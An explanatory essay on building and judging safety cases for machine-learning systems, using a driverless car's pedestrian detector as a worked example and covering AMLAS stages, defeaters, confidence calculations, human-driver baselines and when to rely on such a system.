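1. The scoping stage starts from what could go wrong with the whole car and sets out what the detector must do to prevent it. If a radar could catch the same pedestrian, the detector may need less evidence. The top claim is that the detector meets these requirements in the defined environment, so the stated conditions enter here as context. The engineers assume that the requirements themselves are right, and the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption.
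2. The requirements stage turns these needs into limits that testers can measure. Some limits concern performance. Others concern robustness, and these carry the stated conditions, for example by requiring the detector to work across the whole permitted range of light. Experts or simulations then check that a detector within the limits would make the car safe.
3. In the data stage, developers show that their data cover the stated conditions and log every compromise. The claim is modest, because good data make a safe model possible but can't guarantee one.
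4. During learning, developers record why they chose this type of model and these settings, and test the candidates on their own data. Several candidates may meet every limit, and the best choice for country roads may not be the best for towns, so the conditions affect this decision too.
5. For verification, a sufficiently independent team carries out at least one test or proof for every requirement. The conditions determine the range of its tests.
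6. In deployment, engineers install the detector in the car and test it in realistic scenarios. They predict the errors it will make and show that the car can tolerate them. The stated conditions become things for monitors to check.

Engineers may have to go back several stages. If verification shows that the detector fails in low sun, they may need new data or a different requirement.

AMLAS doesn't require a comparison with people, but the criteria for acceptable risk can include one. Hawkins and colleagues expect the system's engineers to supply these criteria, which can come from an existing system, safety standards, or the views of experts and users. If human drivers are the existing system, the criteria can require the new system to outperform them by a set amount.

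### The detector's argument

For the crossing 50 metres ahead, the top claim could read as follows:

> Under the written conditions, version 1.0 of the detector meets its safety requirements at approved British crossings and misses fewer pedestrians than licensed drivers who watch the same clips.

The context is the table of operating conditions, the description of the car and the protocol for testing the drivers. The carmaker assumes that the car brakes correctly once the detector reports a pedestrian. The top claim then depends on seven sub-claims.

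| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are strict enough for the car to stop safely | Braking tests and expert review | The limits allow large errors in distance |
| The data cover the written conditions | Counts for each combination, and label checks | Every clip labelled "rain" shows drizzle |
| The developers chose a suitable model | Development log and internal tests | They picked the best of 20 models by luck |
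| The detector meets every limit on new clips | Independent results for each slice | Some test clips leaked into training |
| It misses fewer people than drivers do | Paired results and the human protocol | The drivers watched on small screens |
| The car notices when conditions fail and responds safely | Tests of the monitors and fallback | No sensor detects glare |
| The detector in the car is the one that was tested | Version records and tests on the car's computer | The supplier has retrained it |

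The better-than-human result supports only the fifth sub-claim. A detector can beat every driver in the test and still be unsafe because the car's computer is too slow to process each frame.

The first doubt in the table could easily arise in practice. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of requiring a model to locate a feature to within five pixels. With the camera described earlier, five pixels sideways is about 11 centimetres at 50 metres, well within the permitted 50 centimetres. But the camera's estimate of distance on a flat road depends partly on how low a person's feet appear in the image. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, a five-pixel error up or down changes the estimated distance by about four metres. A detector could therefore meet the five-pixel limit and still place someone on the crossing when they are standing well beyond it. The carmaker would have to measure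 distance another way, such as by radar, or set a limit of less than one pixel.

### Reviewers, defeaters and numbers

Someone, usually an expert reviewer, then has to judge whether the argument is good enough. An expert can notice problems that no checklist mentions. But *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter way of building safety cases, points out that outside reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end of a project, when fundamental changes are expensive.

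*Assurance 2.0* therefore asks engineers to search throughout the project for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They record each one and how they dealt with it, as they already do for hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector misses 30% of children in rain. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it to be false. If the rain gauge was miscalibrated, for example, the detector may still work in heavy rain, but every test result that depended on the gauge is in doubt. Engineers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, and see how much of it they can answer.

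The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn. The search for such information has no natural end, because nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods. Where they could, they reproduced the published example and then altered it. For nine of the methods, they found a version that gave an implausible result. One method gave 89% confidence in a system's safety when engineers were 85% sure that their list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86%.

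A second method gave an argument about 21 hazards a sufficiency rating of 0.80. Strongly negative evidence about one hazard lowered the rating only to 0.77. Relabelling 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, lowered it to 0.08. A third method could give top marks to a hazard list written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its rating depended on whether records of their competence existed, not on what those records showed.

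Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that engineers should calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. If an argument's hazard list is almost certainly incomplete, they would reject the argument before calculating its confidence. This answers most of the examples, but not Graydon and Holloway's further objection that nobody has a trustworthy source for the starting figures.

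The carmaker's overall confidence also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the carmaker is 95% sure of each of its seven sub-claims. If they are independent, its confidence that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If it more cautiously adds up the seven doubts of 5%, its confidence is 65%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but now reserve them for special cases, because the result keeps falling as an argument gains layers. The calculations also don't account for why an argument has several parts. Using two different methods to find the same fault should raise confidence, but the calculations lower it. Engineers can still use the low figures as a sign that many small doubts have accumulated.

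A confidence figure is most useful for working out what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂,

where *P* is the probability that the argument is right, *R*₁ is the risk if it is and *R*₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the detector misses 3% of pedestrians if the argument is right and 20% if it is wrong, while people miss 5%. With 95% confidence, the expected miss rate is 3.85%, still better than people's. With 65% confidence it is almost 9%. The detector keeps its expected lead only if the carmaker is more than about 88% sure of the argument.

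Practitioners remain wary of such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite interviews by Diemert and colleagues in which people doubted that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number". Both words and numbers have misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical estimates over their engineers' worries about cold O-rings. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that numerical confidence is hard to establish, but that trying to establish it can improve the argument. That seems the best reason to try, as long as nobody treats a figure above 90% as grounds for approving a car.

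### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Habli, Hawkins and Alexander conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, even though Habli and Hawkins helped write AMLAS. The main review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on existing literature and practitioners' own reports. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites Sujan and Habli, who say better evidence is scarce because serious accidents are rare and industries write safety cases in very different ways.

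The rarer accidents are, the harder it is to measure whether safety cases prevent them. For example, if a type of plant had one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation and safety cases halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 plant-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* describes the first attempt to use safety cases for clinical pathways, which involved nine hospitals.

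The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to show that a system is safe may stop looking for ways it isn't. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports the argument of Leveson, a safety researcher, that developers should instead try to show when a system can become unsafe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of those involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway.

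Habli and colleagues accept that this risk is credible. Searching for defeaters responds to it directly by giving engineers the task Leveson wants them to do. Habli and colleagues also note that most other safety activities have not been proven effective, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. One alternative is a detailed standard that prescribes each precaution, but such standards can go out of date, as the committee found in the 1970s. Writing the argument may also help engineers understand their own system better, a benefit that automatic generation of safety cases could remove.

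A buyer can look for signs of bias by asking which defeaters the developers found and what they changed in response. If a year of searching led to no changes, the developers probably didn't search very hard.

### Whether beating people is enough

A sound argument shows that the detector meets a threshold, but somebody has to choose the threshold. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that what counts as "sufficiently safe" depends heavily on the society and the risks it accepts.

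The simplest human baseline is the average driver or clinician. If driverless cars replace ordinary driving and crash less often than the average driver, fewer people get hurt. Similarly, a hospital's patients would otherwise see whichever doctor is on duty, so across many patients the alternative is the average doctor. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a related engineering principle, "positive risk balance", under which an automated car must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. This is stricter than a comparison with all traffic, which includes old cars.

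The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a careful driver could be less safe in a car that only just beats the average. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore requires safety principles that aim for at least the safety level of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Consultation on the government's draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft proposes a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. *Automated vehicles* argues that a higher standard would have no agreed definition and would delay the benefits.

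The careful and competent driver is also hard to measure, because the draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of a crash rate. An examiner can judge this behaviour during a drive, but no single drive can reveal a fault that appears once in a million miles. The government expects that cars that behave well individually will also be safe as a fleet. It will have to assess the fleet's performance every year, which should show whether this is true. A carmaker could borrow a more concrete definition from the Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The carmaker could recruit such drivers to watch its clips.

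An absolute limit avoids the comparison with people. Suppose a regulator allows one death a year for every 100,000 driverless cars, each of which drives 10,000 miles. That is 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about an eleventh of the American rate in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 billion miles without a death to show that they meet the limit. The limit stays strict even where people drive terribly, but a car that halved the number of deaths would still fail to meet it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists another option from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, which is to reduce the risk until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a carmaker couldn't leave out a cheap improvement just because its cars were already safer than human drivers.

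Any threshold also depends on which harms it counts. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that crash rates leave out incidents in which robotaxis block emergency vehicles or pass school buses. It also points to public transport as a safer alternative to any car. That comparison matters to a city deciding how to spend its money, but not to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi.

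### New victims and the cost of waiting

A system can reduce total harm while increasing harm to one group. Suppose drivers in a city kill 90 adults and 10 children a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 adults and 20 children. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but twice as many children would die. Someone who cares only about the total would accept the cars, while someone who thinks it wrong to put children in more danger for the benefit of adults would reject them, even though 50 more adults would then die each year. It makes sense to look at the results for each group before arguing about the principle, because if most of the extra child deaths would happen near schools, keeping the cars away from schools could avoid those deaths and preserve most of the gain.

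Waiting for certainty can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars would do half the driving. If they are 20% safer than people, deploying them would save 100 lives a year. If they are 50% more dangerous, they would kill an extra 250 people a year. With a 70% chance of the first outcome and a 30% chance of the second, deployment would save 70 lives and lose 75 in an average year, so waiting is slightly better. With an 80% chance that the cars are safer, deployment would save a net 30 lives a year on average. The deaths that delay might cause are therefore a reason to gather evidence quickly and to start with a small fleet.

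### The decision

The carmaker or hospital should set its threshold before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that the system already meets. It can then make one of four decisions.

| Decision | When the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Rely within the written conditions | No serious doubt remains unanswered, and the unfavourable end of each confidence interval meets the threshold, both overall and for every important group, with the monitors and fallback included |
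| Rely within narrower conditions | The system falls short only in conditions that it can recognise and avoid, and it is still useful without them |
| Rely with supervision | A person has the time and information to catch its errors, and tests of the person and system together meet the threshold |
| Do not rely | None of the above is true |

In the invented test of 1,000 pedestrians, the detector beat humans overall but missed three times as many children in rain, so the rule doesn't allow relying on it in all the written conditions. Those conditions could be narrowed to dry weather, since the car can avoid rain but not children. In dry weather the detector missed 24 of 900 pedestrians and humans missed 47, which looks like a good case for the narrower conditions.

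However, in dry weather the detector missed 8 of the 100 children and people missed 7. If these results are treated as independent, the detector could be about eight percentage points worse than people. If the carmaker accepts a difference of at most two points for any group, it needs about 2,700 clips of children for the detector and as many for people, assuming the two are equally good. Supervision can't make up for the missing evidence, because nobody can correct the detector in the three seconds before the car reaches the crossing. For now, the decision is not to rely on the detector.

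The carmaker can still collect evidence in the meantime through shadow deployment, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as running the new system in its real environment while an established system stays in control. For a hospital, they suggest a six-month trial in which a program for eye disease advises clinicians, who make the diagnoses and can overrule it. The hospital would be relying on the program under supervision, and it should measure how often the clinicians correct the program's mistakes and how often they reject its right answers.

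A decision to rely on a system lasts only as long as the argument for it does. The safety case should therefore list the events that require a fresh review:

- The developer changes the model, the camera or the computer. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage again for every update.
- A supplier changes a model that the system depends on. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that this can happen without notice when a product uses another company's language model.
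- The operator wants to use the system in a new place, for a new group of people or with less supervision.
- Someone discovers a fault in the evidence, such as leaked test data.
- The system does something dangerous that the argument didn't predict, even if nobody gets hurt, as when a Waymo car drove into floodwater.
- The people in the baseline improve, for example because new cars give drivers better warnings.
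- Errors, alarms or time outside the stated conditions exceed the rates in the argument.

The written argument needs to state how many failures would trigger a review, or people will explain away each bad month. Suppose it predicts ten missed pedestrians a month across the fleet. If the misses are independent, chance would produce 18 or more in only about 1.4% of months, so a rule that calls for a review at 18 would raise a false alarm about once in six years. The rule would also be slow to detect a rise in the true rate to 15 a month, because the fleet would then reach 18 in only about one month in four.
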